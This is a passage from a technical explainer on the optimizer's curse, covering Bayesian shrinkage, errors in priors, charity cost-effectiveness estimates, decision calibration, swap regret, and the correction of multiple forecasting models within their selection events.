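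In one of the paper's examples, a company tests many different product changes and launches those with good results. The posterior for a launched change then needs no further adjustment. In another example, a company tests one change repeatedly and estimates its effect only from the tests that pass. Here the posterior does need adjusting, because all the tests share a single true effect.

Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, similarly warns about an experimenter who takes 200 measurements of one treatment, splits them into ten samples of 20, and reports the highest sample mean. Suppose the prior is correct, and both the prior and the noise in a sample mean have a standard deviation of one. With ten different treatments, the highest sample mean averages 2.18. Shrinking it by half gives an average of 1.09, which equals the chosen treatment's average true effect. With ten samples of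 one treatment, the highest mean averages 1.54 and shrinks to 0.77, but the treatment's true effect averages zero because choosing among samples of the same treatment doesn't select a better one.

The earlier example of two models forecasting a common payoff has the same structure. Each model had already applied Bayes' rule correctly to its own signal, but selection still made the chosen report too high. Shrinkage works for a manager who can see all the estimates and knows how they are related, but not for a model that has access only to its own.

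### What happens when the prior is wrong

A manager with a correct prior is not disappointed on average, but few managers know the correct prior. The table shows the three-project case again. The true values actually have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and the chosen project is worth 0.60 on average.

| Prior the manager assumes | Factor $\alpha$ | Average forecast for the chosen project | Bias |
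|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.24 | −0.36 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 (correct) | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 2 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| No prior (raw estimates) | 1 | 1.20 | 0.60 |

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* discusses the puzzle of how a very wide prior can remove the bias in raw estimates while barely changing them. Such a prior removes the bias only if true values really are that spread out, in which case noise seldom affects which project wins. The post suggests that because people are unsure, they usually assume a prior wider than the real distribution and so correct too little.

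The choice of project is less sensitive to the prior's width than the forecast is. When choosing between projects A and B, a manager earns 0.40 on average with the correct prior and 0.32 with the raw estimates. The average is 0.39 if the prior's standard deviation is half the correct value, and 0.37 if it is twice the correct value. An error in the prior mean can do more harm. A manager who assumes that projects are worth 2 on average, when they are really worth zero, earns only 0.19, because the correction moves B's noisy estimate most of the way up to 2 and the manager chooses B too often.

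A commenter under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* invented a game in which the prior's width decides the choice. Ten boxes contain gold coins. One is correctly labelled 50 coins. The other nine each contain 45, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest label is 60. A player who correctly expects these nine to average 45 coins, and thinks their contents vary with a standard deviation of 5, would estimate that the box labelled 60 holds about 49 coins and take the sure 50. With a standard deviation of 10, the estimate is about 54, and the player takes the worse box. The player's choice changes at a standard deviation of about 5.8.

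The forecast also depends on how the options are assumed to be related. In one of Senn's examples, the best of five drugs has an observed effect of 3, the other four average 1, the prior mean is zero, and the noise variance is half the prior variance. If the drugs' true effects are independent, the forecast for the best drug is 2. If all five have the same true effect, it is 1.27. If a quarter of the variance in true effects is common to the class and the rest is particular to each drug, the forecast is 2.08, slightly higher than in the independent case, because the other drugs' results are also above the prior mean and suggest that the class as a whole is too.

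Data on a single drug can't distinguish these cases, because the overall variance is the same in all of them. Senn and Dawid both find this dependence on the prior disturbing. Dawid commented on Senn's 2013 post that selection can make Bayesian conclusions enormously more sensitive to the prior, and warned that a convenient prior adopted without much thought may lead to conclusions nobody should believe.

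Mudd and colleagues try to limit the damage from a wrong prior by shrinking some estimates less than others. They give each experiment its own uncertain prior variance, so their method can shrink an unusually large result less than ordinary shrinkage would. In simulations, they gave the analysis a wrong prior mean, drew true effects with more extreme values than the prior allowed for, and selected on a second outcome that the analysis ignored. Ordinary shrinkage was best when the prior was correct, but their method did better when the prior was wrong. It also beat the raw estimates in every setting they tried.

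In 167 real experiments with replications, ordinary shrinkage reduced the average absolute error by about 12 percent and the hybrid reduced it by about 21 percent. This is good evidence that shrinkage improves accuracy, but weaker evidence that it removes the winner's curse. Even the raw estimates' 90 percent intervals had 92 percent coverage, so selection may not have biased those estimates much.

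### Learning the prior from many decisions

Ben-Haim asks where the prior should come from. One answer is to estimate it from the options themselves. In the worked case, the estimates have a variance of 2, so an analyst who knows that the noise variance is 1 can subtract it and conclude that the true values have a variance of 1. This calculation is nearly useless with only three projects, but it can be quite accurate with hundreds of similar ones. When the prior mean is in doubt, Smith and Winkler suggest putting a second prior on it, which shrinks each estimate towards a weighted average of the original prior mean and the mean of all the estimates.

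In his July 2026 post *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman discussed a problem that involves many similar decisions. Chance first determines the situation, and the decision-maker then chooses between two options with uncertain payoffs, which together form a decision tree. For example, a clinic doesn't know which type of patient will come next, but has two possible treatments for each type. It wants to choose well for each type and to know how much the whole arrangement is worth on average.

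If the clinic averages the estimated payoffs of the treatments it would choose, the result is too high. Averaging over more types of patient doesn't help, because the bias is positive for each type and so doesn't cancel. With the same prior and noise as in the worked case, the clinic would value the tree at 0.80 when it is worth 0.40, whether it has ten types of patient or a thousand.

Gelman, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu proposed two remedies in a 2007 paper. Hierarchical Bayesian analysis estimates the prior from all the branches and shrinks each payoff towards it. The parametric bootstrap simulates new data from a fitted model, in which the true value is known, measures how much the procedure overstates that value, and subtracts that amount from the original estimate.

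The bootstrap still depends on the fitted model. If the clinic simulates from the raw estimates as if they were the true payoffs, it will find an average bias of about 0.33 instead of 0.40. Raw estimates are more spread out than true payoffs, so the simulated treatments are easier to tell apart than the real ones.

Gelman notes that Smith and Winkler consider one choice among many options with different levels of uncertainty, while his own paper considers many choices between two options. He regards both as cases of one general principle. But the difference matters to someone who needs a prior, because many comparable choices provide the data to estimate it.

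### Doing without a prior

A second, independent estimate of the chosen project makes a prior unnecessary for the forecast. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that if a manager chooses with one unbiased estimate and forecasts with another, the average disappointment is zero. But the choice then uses only part of the evidence. If the manager in the worked case splits the evidence for each project into two equal halves and chooses with one of them, the chosen project is worth 0.49 on average instead of 0.60.

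Ben-Haim proposes replacing the forecast with info-gap analysis, in which the manager sets a minimum acceptable value $q$ and chooses the project whose estimate $V_i$ could have the largest error, relative to its typical error $s_i$, without the project's true value falling below $q$. For a single project, this margin is $(V_i-q)/s_i$. Suppose a safer project has an estimate of 1.2 and a typical error of 0.5, and a riskier one has an estimate of 2 and a typical error of 2. The safer project wins if the minimum is 0.5, and the riskier one wins if the minimum is above about 0.93. This method requires no assumption about how true values are distributed, but it doesn't predict the chosen project's value.

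### The argument among charity evaluators

The problem is hard for charity evaluators because they compare very different programs and may never learn the programs' true effects. Coverage Critic (2019) used a simple model to argue that even moderate uncertainty could lead an evaluator to greatly overstate the value of its top program. One example it gave was GiveWell, which recommends charities partly on estimated cost-effectiveness and acknowledges substantial uncertainty about the deworming programs on its list.

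In 2022 GiveWell ran a contest for criticism of its work and gave one of two first prizes to Noah Haber. By GiveWell's summary, he argued that it was likely to allocate money poorly unless it accounted properly for uncertainty. Another entry measured the uncertainty in each parameter of GiveWell's model. *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification*, a later post by one of that entry's three co-authors, uses those measurements to make an explicit Bayesian adjustment and urges GiveWell to adopt the approach. The post argues that an evaluator should discount uncertain estimates even if it cares only about the average result. The example of projects A and B supports this, since discounting the noisier estimate raised the average payoff.

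In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, GiveWell replies that it already mostly deals with the curse by adjusting important inputs sceptically before they enter the calculation. It concedes that it hasn't always done this. It plans to do so more consistently and to check more routinely how sensitive its results are to its assumptions.

Adjusting the inputs can work in principle. If cost-effectiveness is the product of independent quantities, and each input is the expected value of its quantity given the evidence, then multiplying the inputs gives the correct expected value, and no separate correction for selection is needed. But this doesn't correct errors in the model's structure, and it fails if the inputs' errors are related. Sensitivity checks can show that an estimate is fragile, but they don't lower it.

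If an evaluator adjusts the estimate for only one of two programs, the unadjusted program has an unfair advantage when both look good. Suppose the two programs have the same prior and noise as in the worked case. With raw estimates for both, the bias is 0.40. Halving only one of the estimates reduces the bias to 0.25, but the average payoff also falls slightly, from 0.40 to 0.38.

Some people who accept the theory doubt that anyone can apply it. A contributor to *Optimizer's curse*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum (a site about doing good effectively), had grown more sceptical of the standard Bayesian adjustment in practice and considered offering a large bounty for a method that worked. The doubt is reasonable when it concerns the forecasts themselves, because an evaluator with the wrong prior will publish figures that are too high or too low. It is a weaker objection to discounting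 noisy estimates when choosing between programs. In the example with projects A and B, using a prior whose standard deviation was wrong by a factor of two still captured most of the possible gain, as long as the prior's mean was about right.

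## One forecaster and one decision-maker: forecasts that are accurate for each action taken

Shrinkage depends on a prior, which may be wrong. A forecaster that makes many forecasts and later sees the outcomes can instead look at the cases in which its forecasts led to a particular decision, compare those forecasts with the outcomes, and correct for the difference. The simplest setting has one forecaster and one decision-maker. Selection still occurs without competing forecasts, because the decision-maker takes the action that looks best under the forecast.

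A skipper decides each morning whether to sail. Sailing pays 1 if the sea is calm and 0 if it is rough, and staying in port to mend nets pays 0.7. A forecaster puts the chance of a calm sea at 0.8 on half of all days and at 0.2 on the other half. The sea is calm on 60 percent of the days with the high forecast and 40 percent of the days with the low one. The forecasts are unbiased on average, since forecasts and outcomes both average 0.5. But the skipper sails only when the forecast is 0.8, and those trips pay 0.6 on average. Over all days, the self-assessed payoff averages 0.75, while the realized payoff averages 0.65, which is less than the 0.7 the skipper would earn by always staying in port.

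The forecaster can correct this by lowering the forecast to 0.6 on the days when the skipper sails and raising it to 0.4 on the others. The skipper then stays in port every day. Because the correction has changed the decisions, the forecaster has to check its forecasts again for the new groups of days. Here there is only one group, and its average forecast of 0.5 is right.

### Why accuracy for each action leaves no swap regret

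Swap regret is how much a decision-maker could have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. Before the correction, the skipper could have gained 0.1 on half of all days by replacing every trip with a day in port, so the swap regret was 0.05.

Forecasts that are unbiased given the chosen action leave no swap regret, provided that payoffs are linear in the outcome. Let $p$ be the forecast and $y$ the outcome, each of which may be a list of several numbers. Let $u(a,y)$ be the payoff of action $a$, and suppose that the decision-maker always takes the action with the highest $u(a,p)$. Now take all the cases in which this action is $a$, and suppose that the average forecast in them equals the average outcome. For any alternative $b$,

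$$E[u(b,y)\mid a] = E[u(b,p)\mid a] \le E[u(a,p)\mid a] = E[u(a,y)\mid a].$$

The two equalities hold because the average of a linear payoff depends only on the average outcome, which equals the average forecast. The inequality holds because $a$ looked at least as good as $b$ in each of these cases. Replacing any action $a$ with any other action $b$ would therefore not have helped. The last equality also shows that the self-assessed payoff of $a$ equals its realized payoff on average, so the forecaster is self-consistent.

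Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making*, prove a version that allows for errors. Suppose that, over $T$ rounds, the forecast errors in the rounds with action $a$ add up to at most $\alpha_a$ for each forecast quantity. Suppose also that no payoff changes by more than $L$ times the largest change in any of those quantities. The swap regret is then at most

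$$\frac{2L}{T}\sum_a \alpha_a.$$

The factor of 2 is there because an error can make the chosen action look too good and the alternative look too bad at the same time.

Forecasts can be accurate for each action without being calibrated. In the next example, the skipper can still earn 0.7 in port, and each forecast comes up on a quarter of all days.

| Forecast chance of calm | Actual share of calm days | Skipper's action |
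|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85 | Sail |
| 0.75 | 0.85 | Sail |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Stay in port |
| 0.20 | 0 | Stay in port |

None of the four forecasts is right, but forecasts and outcomes both average 0.85 on the sailing days and 0.40 on the port days. The skipper therefore expects an average of 0.775, gets it, and has no swap regret.

The skipper could still do better by sailing when the forecast is 0.60, which would raise the average payoff to 0.80. Swap regret doesn't count this gain, because it only considers switching to sailing on all the days in port, including those with a forecast of 0.20. The guarantee also doesn't hold for other decision-makers. A skipper who can earn 0.9 in port will sail only when the forecast is 0.95 but earns only 0.85 on those trips, which gives a swap regret of 0.0125.

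### Choosing the groups

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires forecasts to be calibrated within each of many groups at once, even if the groups overlap. For the skipper, the groups might be winter days, days with an east wind and days after a storm. Correcting the winter forecasts also changes the forecasts for some east-wind days, and may make them worse.

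A common algorithm looks for a group, or the cases in a group that received a particular forecast, where the average error is large. It shifts the forecasts there by the average error and then searches again. Each shift lowers the average squared error by the group's share of cases times the square of its average error. Correcting a group with 10 percent of the cases and an average error of 0.2 lowers it by 0.004. The squared error can't fall below zero, so the process has to end.

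Decision calibration uses groups defined by the action that the decision-maker takes. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, introduced it for forecasts that give a probability for each of several classes, such as different skin diseases. They describe a decision-maker by a loss function $\ell$, where a loss is a negative payoff. Let $\delta$ be a rule that turns a forecast $\hat p$ into an action, $Y$ the true class, and $\hat Y$ a class drawn at random from the forecast probabilities. Forecasts are decision calibrated for a set of loss functions if

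$$E[\ell(\hat Y,\delta(\hat p))] = E[\ell(Y,\delta(\hat p))]$$

for every $\ell$ in the set and every rule $\delta$ that is optimal for some loss function in the set. A decision-maker can then work out the average loss of any of these rules from the forecasts alone. This is useful to a hospital that can't follow up all of its patients. It also follows that a decision-maker can't do better by using the rule that suits someone else's loss function.

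If the set contains only one loss function, this condition is weaker than being unbiased given the action. Suppose the skipper chooses between northern and southern waters, and the forecast payoff is always 0.6 for the north and 0.4 for the south. The north does pay 0.6 on average, but the south would pay 0.9. The skipper goes north and receives the forecast payoff on average, so the condition holds, but the swap regret is 0.3. To rule out such regret, the forecasts also have to be right about the actions not taken, which Noarov and colleagues require explicitly. In Zhao's setting, this follows if the condition holds for every loss function with the same number of actions.

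### Why this is cheaper than full calibration

Full calibration requires accuracy for every possible forecast, and the number of possible forecasts grows exponentially with the number of quantities forecast. With seven skin conditions and probabilities in steps of 0.1, there are 8,008 possible forecasts. In steps of 0.01 there are about 1.7 billion, and almost none of them would come up often enough to check. A hospital that only decides whether to treat a lesion has two groups to check, the lesions it treats and those it doesn't, however finely the forecaster divides the probabilities.

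Serving every decision-maker who has $K$ actions is harder, because each one groups the forecasts differently. But the groups always have flat boundaries in the space of forecasts, which limits how varied they can be. Zhao and colleagues show that the number of cases needed grows only polynomially with the number of actions, the number of classes and $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the error allowed. The tolerance is essential, because exact accuracy for every such grouping would amount to full calibration. A flat boundary can separate one extreme forecast from all the others, so that forecast's error would have to be zero. The same argument then applies to the next most extreme forecast, and so on.

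Their algorithm repeatedly finds the grouping with the largest errors and shifts the forecasts in each of its groups by the average error there. It takes on the order of $K/\epsilon^2$ rounds and, apart from sampling error, does not increase the squared error. Finding the worst grouping can take a lot of computation. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with two actions. Zhao and colleagues use gradient descent on a smoothed version of the problem, which works in practice but may miss the worst grouping.

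They tested the method on a network that classifies images of skin lesions into seven categories with about 90 percent accuracy. In one example, a hospital uses the forecasts to decide whether to treat each patient. The hospital's true loss was generally much greater than the loss it would have predicted, and recalibration almost closed the gap. They also tried 500 random loss functions with three actions each. About five rounds of correction reduced both the average gap and the largest gap, but the decisions themselves improved only slightly, so most of the benefit came from predicting the loss more accurately. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the gap shrank by less, and the method was more prone to overfitting.

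These guarantees are about averages, so a hospital with decision-calibrated forecasts knows its average loss over all patients but can't promise any one patient that the expected loss is low. Errors for different groups of cases can also cancel out. If forecasts are too high in winter and too low in summer, a skipper who knows the season can make better decisions than the forecasts alone would lead to, even if they are accurate over the whole year for each action. Zhao and colleagues leave decisions that use such extra information to multicalibration.

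### Forecasting without assumptions about outcomes

Zhao's method learns from past cases and assumes that future cases will come from the same population. Noarov and colleagues drop this assumption. In each round, their forecaster may see some context, such as the season, before it issues a forecast and learns the outcome. The outcome can depend in any way on earlier rounds, and an opponent who knows the forecasting method may even choose it.

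The forecaster starts with a list of events on which its forecasts should be unbiased. An event may depend on the context and on the forecast itself, so both "the skipper sails" and "the skipper sails in winter" can be events. The forecaster can therefore combine the groups of multicalibration with those of decision calibration.

For $d$ forecast quantities, $M$ events and $T$ rounds, the bound for each event and each quantity is

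$$E\left|\sum_{t\,:\,\text{event occurs}} (p_t-y_t)\right| \le O\left(\ln(2dMT)+\sqrt{n\,\ln(2dMT)}\right),$$

where $n$ is the expected number of rounds in which the event occurs. Dividing by $n$ shows that the average error in those rounds shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so an event has to occur a hundred times as often for the bound on its average error to fall by a factor of ten. The length of the list matters much less. With ten quantities and a million rounds, going from 10 events to 10,000 raises the square-root term by about 17 percent. It does increase the computing time, though, which grows polynomially with the number of events.

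If a decision-maker has $K$ actions, the list needs only $K$ events, one for each action. The bound and the earlier theorem together give an average swap regret of order $\sqrt{K\ln(KT)/t}$ after $t$ rounds. This is the best possible rate apart from the logarithmic factor. To serve several decision-makers, the forecaster adds $K$ events for each of them.

The forecaster has to randomize because its forecast determines which event occurs, so an opponent who can predict the forecast can always make it inaccurate. Suppose the skipper sails only if the forecast probability of calm seas is above 0.7. The opponent makes the sea rough whenever the forecast is above 0.7 and calm whenever it isn't. Each forecast on a sailing day is then too high by more than 0.7, and each forecast on a port day is too low by at least 0.3.

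The forecaster can solve this problem by tossing a coin. Suppose that past forecasts were too high on sailing days and too low on port days, by the same total amount. The forecaster now tosses a fair coin to choose between 0.7 and a number just above it. If the sea is rough, the forecast is too high by about 0.7. With equal chance, this either adds 0.7 to the excess on sailing days or cancels 0.7 of the shortfall on port days. If the sea is calm, the forecast is too low by about 0.3, which either cancels 0.3 of the excess or adds 0.3 to the shortfall. Whether the sea is rough or calm, the expected change in the combined error is about zero. The opponent can't prevent this as long as the outcome doesn't depend on the current toss.

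In general, the algorithm keeps a running total of the errors for each event and gives more weight to the larger totals. It then picks its forecast at random, using probabilities chosen so that the weighted errors are expected to balance whatever the outcome. Such probabilities always exist, by the minimax theorem of game theory. A forecaster who knew the outcome in advance could forecast it and make no error, and the theorem implies that a randomized forecast can do about as well on average without that knowledge.

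Full calibration is harder to guarantee in this setting. Qiao and Valiant proved in 2021 that no method can keep the total calibration error to the order of $\sqrt{T}$ even for a single yes-or-no outcome, although this rate is possible for swap regret. The difference is far larger when there are many quantities to forecast. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) cites two 2025 results that calibration to within $\epsilon$ can take a number of rounds exponential in a power of $1/\epsilon$. *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (2025) proves such a bound by showing that a faster method would also reduce swap regret faster than is possible when there are very many actions. But for yes-or-no outcomes, Hu and Wu showed in 2024 that one forecaster can keep swap regret low for all decision-makers at once, at close to the $\sqrt{T}$ rate.

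Using one event for every action makes the list of events too long when there are very many actions. A driver crossing a city, for example, may have an enormous number of routes. Noarov and colleagues instead use one event for each road, which occurs if the chosen route includes that road. This works because the delay on a route is the sum of the delays on its roads. The guarantee is weaker than for swap regret, since it only compares the driver's choices with the best single route. But it can hold separately on particular sets of days, such as rainy days when the chosen route includes a toll road.

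### Payoffs that aren't linear

The proof that there is no swap regret assumes linear payoffs, which rules out risk aversion. Suppose a fishing trip brings in 0 or 100 with equal chance, while a day in port brings in 49 for certain. The forecaster correctly predicts an average of 50 from the trip. If the skipper's satisfaction is the square root of income, a certain 50 would be worth 7.07 and the day in port is worth 7. A skipper who treats the forecast as certain will therefore sail, even though the trip's average satisfaction is only 5.

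If the forecaster knows the skipper's payoff function, it can forecast the satisfaction from each action instead of the income. It is harder to make one forecast that works for many different payoff functions. Lu, Roth and Shi (2025), in *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses*, have the forecaster predict a fixed set of functions of the outcome, chosen so that any payoff function in a given family is approximately a weighted sum of them. The payoffs are then approximately linear in what the forecaster predicts, so the earlier argument applies.

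The number of functions needed depends on the family of payoffs. For $d$ quantities between 0 and 1, suppose payoffs can be any functions that change no faster than the outcome does. The paper's method needs about $10^d$ functions to approximate them to within 0.1, which is 1,000 for three quantities and 10 billion for ten. If the loss is a sum of squared differences, $2d$ functions are enough and there is no approximation error. The method is therefore practical for some common families but not for arbitrary payoffs in many dimensions.

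*Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves that if decision-makers always take the action that looks best, checking whether forecasts are decision calibrated takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{m}$ cases, where $m$ is the number of functions. This doesn't prove that producing such forecasts is equally hard, since always forecasting the overall average trivially passes the check. But the known ways of correcting an informative forecaster all rely on such checks.

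The number of cases no longer depends on $m$ if decision-makers choose at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{-\beta \times \text{predicted loss}}$. A tiny change in the forecast changes these probabilities only slightly, even if it changes which action looks best. But decision-makers then sometimes take an action that looks worse. A higher $\beta$ makes this rarer but makes the choice more sensitive to small changes in the forecast.

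### Testing forecasts for swap regret

A user of someone else's forecasts may want to test them on a sample. The skipper can do this easily by comparing the average forecast with the share of calm days for each of two actions. Finding one measure that limits the swap regret of every decision-maker, including those with unlimited actions, is much harder.

Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, show why using the example of a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In any sample, each forecast comes up only once. A decision-maker who names a number, and whose loss is the squared distance between that number and the outcome, will name the forecast. With hindsight, they could have replaced each number with the actual outcome, 0 or 1. Every forecast is at least 1/3 away from the outcome,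 so the swap regret in the sample is at least 1/9, however large the sample is. The test would therefore fail a forecaster that has no swap regret in the population.

The paper's solution is for decision-makers to round forecasts before acting on them, so that the same number comes up many times. Its new measure of calibration error also rounds forecasts, using a grid spacing that balances rounding error against calibration error. A decision-maker who rounds in the same way has swap regret of at most four times this measure.

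The error in estimating this measure from $T$ cases shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors, and no measure with such a guarantee can do much better. The best earlier measure's error shrank as $1/T^{1/3}$. These results cover only yes-or-no outcomes, so they don't yet give a test for the forecasts of many quantities where decision calibration saves the most.

### A forecaster with its own interests

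A forecaster may also care which action the decision-maker takes. For example, a government agency might forecast growing conditions partly to influence which crops farmers plant. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) studies a sender that chooses, among all decision-calibrated forecasters in a given class, the one that best serves its own interests. The paper gives an algorithm that uses past data to find a nearly optimal choice. People who follow the resulting forecasts still have low swap regret, so they would gain little by replacing one action with another.

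But they may gain very little from the forecasts. Suppose the harbour authority charges a fee for every trip and knows each morning whether the sea will be calm, which it is on half of all days. The skipper can still earn 0.7 in port. If the authority forecast 1 on calm days and 0 on rough ones, the skipper would sail on half of all days and earn 0.85 on average. To collect more fees, it instead forecasts 0.71 on every calm day and on just enough rough days to make that forecast calibrated, and it forecasts 0 on the rest. The skipper now sails on about 70 percent of days. The forecasts are calibrated and leave no swap regret, but the skipper earns only about 0.71 on average, barely more than the 0.7 from never sailing.

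## Several models, one chosen: correcting each model where it is selected

When a system has several models, it follows the one with the highest self-assessed payoff, so its action depends on all the forecasts rather than on a single model's. A model whose forecasts are accurate on average for each action it recommends can still be too optimistic in the cases where the system follows it. Globus-Harris and colleagues therefore group the cases by which model has the highest self-assessed payoff, check every model's forecasts within each group, and correct those that are wrong on average.

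### From forecasts to a portfolio

Consider a fund that chooses a portfolio each month. It first sees some information $x$, such as past returns and interest rates. Each model uses this information to forecast the returns of $d$ assets, and $h_i(x)$ is model $i$'s list of forecasts. The fund learns the actual returns, $y$, at the end of the month. A portfolio $a$ is a list of weights, one for each asset, and it earns

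$$a\cdot y = a_1y_1+a_2y_2+\dots+a_dy_d.$$

Model $i$ recommends the portfolio $\pi_i(x)$, which has the highest forecast return $a\cdot h_i(x)$ among the portfolios the fund's rules allow. In some of their experiments, Globus-Harris and colleagues require the weights to add up to one and the variance of the portfolio's return to stay below a limit. Because payoffs have to be linear in the returns, the fund can account for a dislike of risk only through a limit of this kind. The rules can otherwise take any form. For example, the fund might require each asset it buys to receive at least 5 percent of its money.

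For example, suppose the fund splits all its money between two assets, A and B, with at most 60 percent in either. Every model then recommends 60 percent in the asset with the higher forecast and 40 percent in the other. If a model forecasts 8 percent for A and 4 percent for B, its self-assessed payoff is $0.6\times 8+0.4\times 4=6.4$ percent. If A returns 3 percent and B returns 5 percent, the realized payoff is 3.8 percent.

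The fund buys the portfolio of the model with the highest self-assessed payoff. When the aim is to minimize something, such as a driver's travel time, the system follows the model with the lowest prediction.

### Two obstacles

A model's self-assessed payoff may be unrelated to what its portfolio earns. Adding 10 percentage points to all of a model's forecasts doesn't change the portfolios it recommends or their returns. But it raises the model's self-assessed payoff by 10 points, so the fund will probably follow that model every month.

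The problem can also arise when a model's forecasts are right on average for every asset. Suppose that A and B both return 4 percent on average, whatever the models forecast. Model P always forecasts 4 percent for B. For A, it forecasts 8 percent in half the months and 0 percent in the other half. P's portfolio holds 60 percent in A and the rest in B when the forecast for A is 8 percent, and 40 percent in A when the forecast is 0. Its self-assessed payoff is 6.4 percent in the first case and 2.4 percent in the second, an average of 4.4 percent. The portfolio earns 4 percent on average, less than P forecasts, because it holds more of A when P's forecast for A is too high.

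Lowering all of P's forecasts by 0.4 points fixes this. P's portfolios stay the same, and its self-assessed payoff is now either 6 or 2 percent. The average is 4 percent, which is what P earns, so P is self-consistent.

Choosing between models creates the other obstacle. Suppose the fund also has a model Q, which always forecasts 4 percent for both assets and is therefore self-consistent too. The fund follows P when P's self-assessed payoff is 6 percent and follows Q when P's is 2 percent. The average self-assessed payoff of the model it follows is 5 percent, but the fund earns 4 percent on average. P's self-assessed payoffs are right on average over all months, but the fund follows P only in the months when they are 2 points too high.

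### The condition that each model has to meet

Globus-Harris and colleagues require every model to be self-consistent within its own selection event. For each model $i$,

$$E\big[\pi_i(x)\cdot (h_i(x)-y)\,\big|\, i \text{ has the highest self-assessed payoff}\big]=0.$$

The expression inside the brackets is the sum of the model's forecast errors for the assets, each multiplied by that asset's weight. This sum equals the model's self-assessed payoff minus its realized payoff. The condition is that the two payoffs are equal on average over the months when the fund follows the model. If this holds for all $k$ models, the selection bias is zero, because it is the average of the $k$ models' mean differences, weighted by how often the fund follows each model.

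The forecasts for individual assets can still be wrong. If a model overestimates the return of an asset with a 60 percent weight by 2 points and underestimates the return of an asset with a 40 percent weight by 3 points, the errors cancel.

The method needs each model's forecasts as well as its recommendations so that it can correct the forecasts. Leaving P's forecasts unchanged and subtracting 2 points from its self-assessed payoff whenever the fund would have followed it would be simpler and would also meet the condition. But P's recommendation would stay at 60 percent in A because of a forecast that is much too high. If A really returned only 3 percent on average in those months, correcting the forecasts would show that B was the better asset, and P's recommended portfolio would change.

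### Which cases to group together

The algorithm is designed to achieve more than the condition requires. For every asset, it checks whether a model's average forecast is close to the average outcome in many different groups of cases.

Three things define a group for model $i$: an asset, a range of weights, and the model with the highest self-assessed payoff. One group might contain all months in which model 1 puts between 30 and 40 percent in asset A and model 3 has the highest self-assessed payoff.

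The weights are necessary because the errors in P's original forecasts varied with them. P's average error for A was zero over all months, but its forecasts averaged 4 points too high when P held 60 percent in A and 4 points too low when P held 40 percent. Within a group where the weight is constant, the average of the weight times the error equals the weight times the average error, so it is zero if the average error is zero. Adding this up over all the groups and assets gives the condition. In practice, the condition holds only approximately because weights vary slightly within a range, and narrower ranges make this part of the error smaller.

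Each group depends on the weight of only one asset, which keeps the number of groups manageable. With 50 assets, ten ranges of weights and five models, there are 2,500 groups for each model. Even with weights in steps of 10 percent, there are about 63 billion possible portfolios, too many to check separately. Checking one asset at a time is enough because payoffs are linear, so each asset's contribution depends only on its own weight and return. Noarov and colleagues used the same fact to check forecasts for each road instead of each route.

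The groups also avoid the rapid growth in combinations that makes cross-calibration hard to check. They use the other models' forecasts only to identify the model with the highest self-assessed payoff, so five models give only five possibilities.

The algorithm corrects each model on the cases where it has the highest self-assessed payoff, and so is selected, and also on the cases where another model is selected. The first corrections are enough to remove the selection bias. Globus-Harris and colleagues need the second to show that the system couldn't have earned much more by following some other model.

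A small average error is acceptable, especially in rare groups. The algorithm leaves a group $C$ alone if

$$\Pr[C]\times\max_j\big|E[y_j-h_{ij}(x)\mid C]\big|\le\alpha,$$

where $h_{ij}(x)$ is model $i$'s forecast for asset $j$ and $\alpha$ is a tolerance that the user chooses. With a tolerance of 0.01 percentage points, the average error can be up to 0.1 points in a group with 10 percent of the months, and up to 1 point in a group with 1 percent of them.

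### The correction step by step

The algorithm uses past cases for which the outcomes are known, and it repeats these steps:

1. Find the action that each model recommends under its current forecasts, and the model with the highest self-assessed payoff in each case. This determines the groups.
2. Look for a group in which some model's average error is larger than the tolerance allows.
3. Add the average of $y-h_i(x)$ in that group to all of the model's forecasts there. This makes the model right on average in the group.
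4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the same groups until every model is within the tolerance.
5. Return to step 1 with the corrected forecasts, because they may have changed the recommended actions and the model with the highest self-assessed payoff. Stop if all the new groups are within the tolerance.

For P and Q, the first set of corrections is enough. In the months when the fund follows P, P forecasts 7.6 percent for A and 3.6 percent for B, while both assets return 4 percent on average, so the algorithm subtracts 3.6 points from P's forecast for A and adds 0.4 points to its forecast for B. In the months when the fund follows Q, P forecasts −0.4 percent for A and 3.6 percent for B, so the algorithm adds 4.4 and 0.4 points. Q's forecasts are already right. Both models now forecast 4 percent for both assets in every month, and the fund earns 4 percent on average whichever model it follows.

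To use the corrected models in a new month, the fund starts with their original forecasts and applies all the corrections in the same order. At each stage, it uses the current forecasts to work out which groups the month belongs to. It doesn't need to know the month's returns, but it has to solve the portfolio problem again at each stage.

Steps 2 and 3 follow the multicalibration procedure in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017), which was motivated by fairness. For example, a lender might give everyone in a poor community the same low forecast of repaying a loan. That forecast can be right on average for the community but is unfair to the people in it who are likely to repay. The 2017 paper defines groups by people's characteristics and the forecaster's own predictions. Globus-Harris and colleagues instead use groups that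 depend on the recommended actions and the other models' forecasts, so correcting one model can change the groups for all of them.

### Why the process stops

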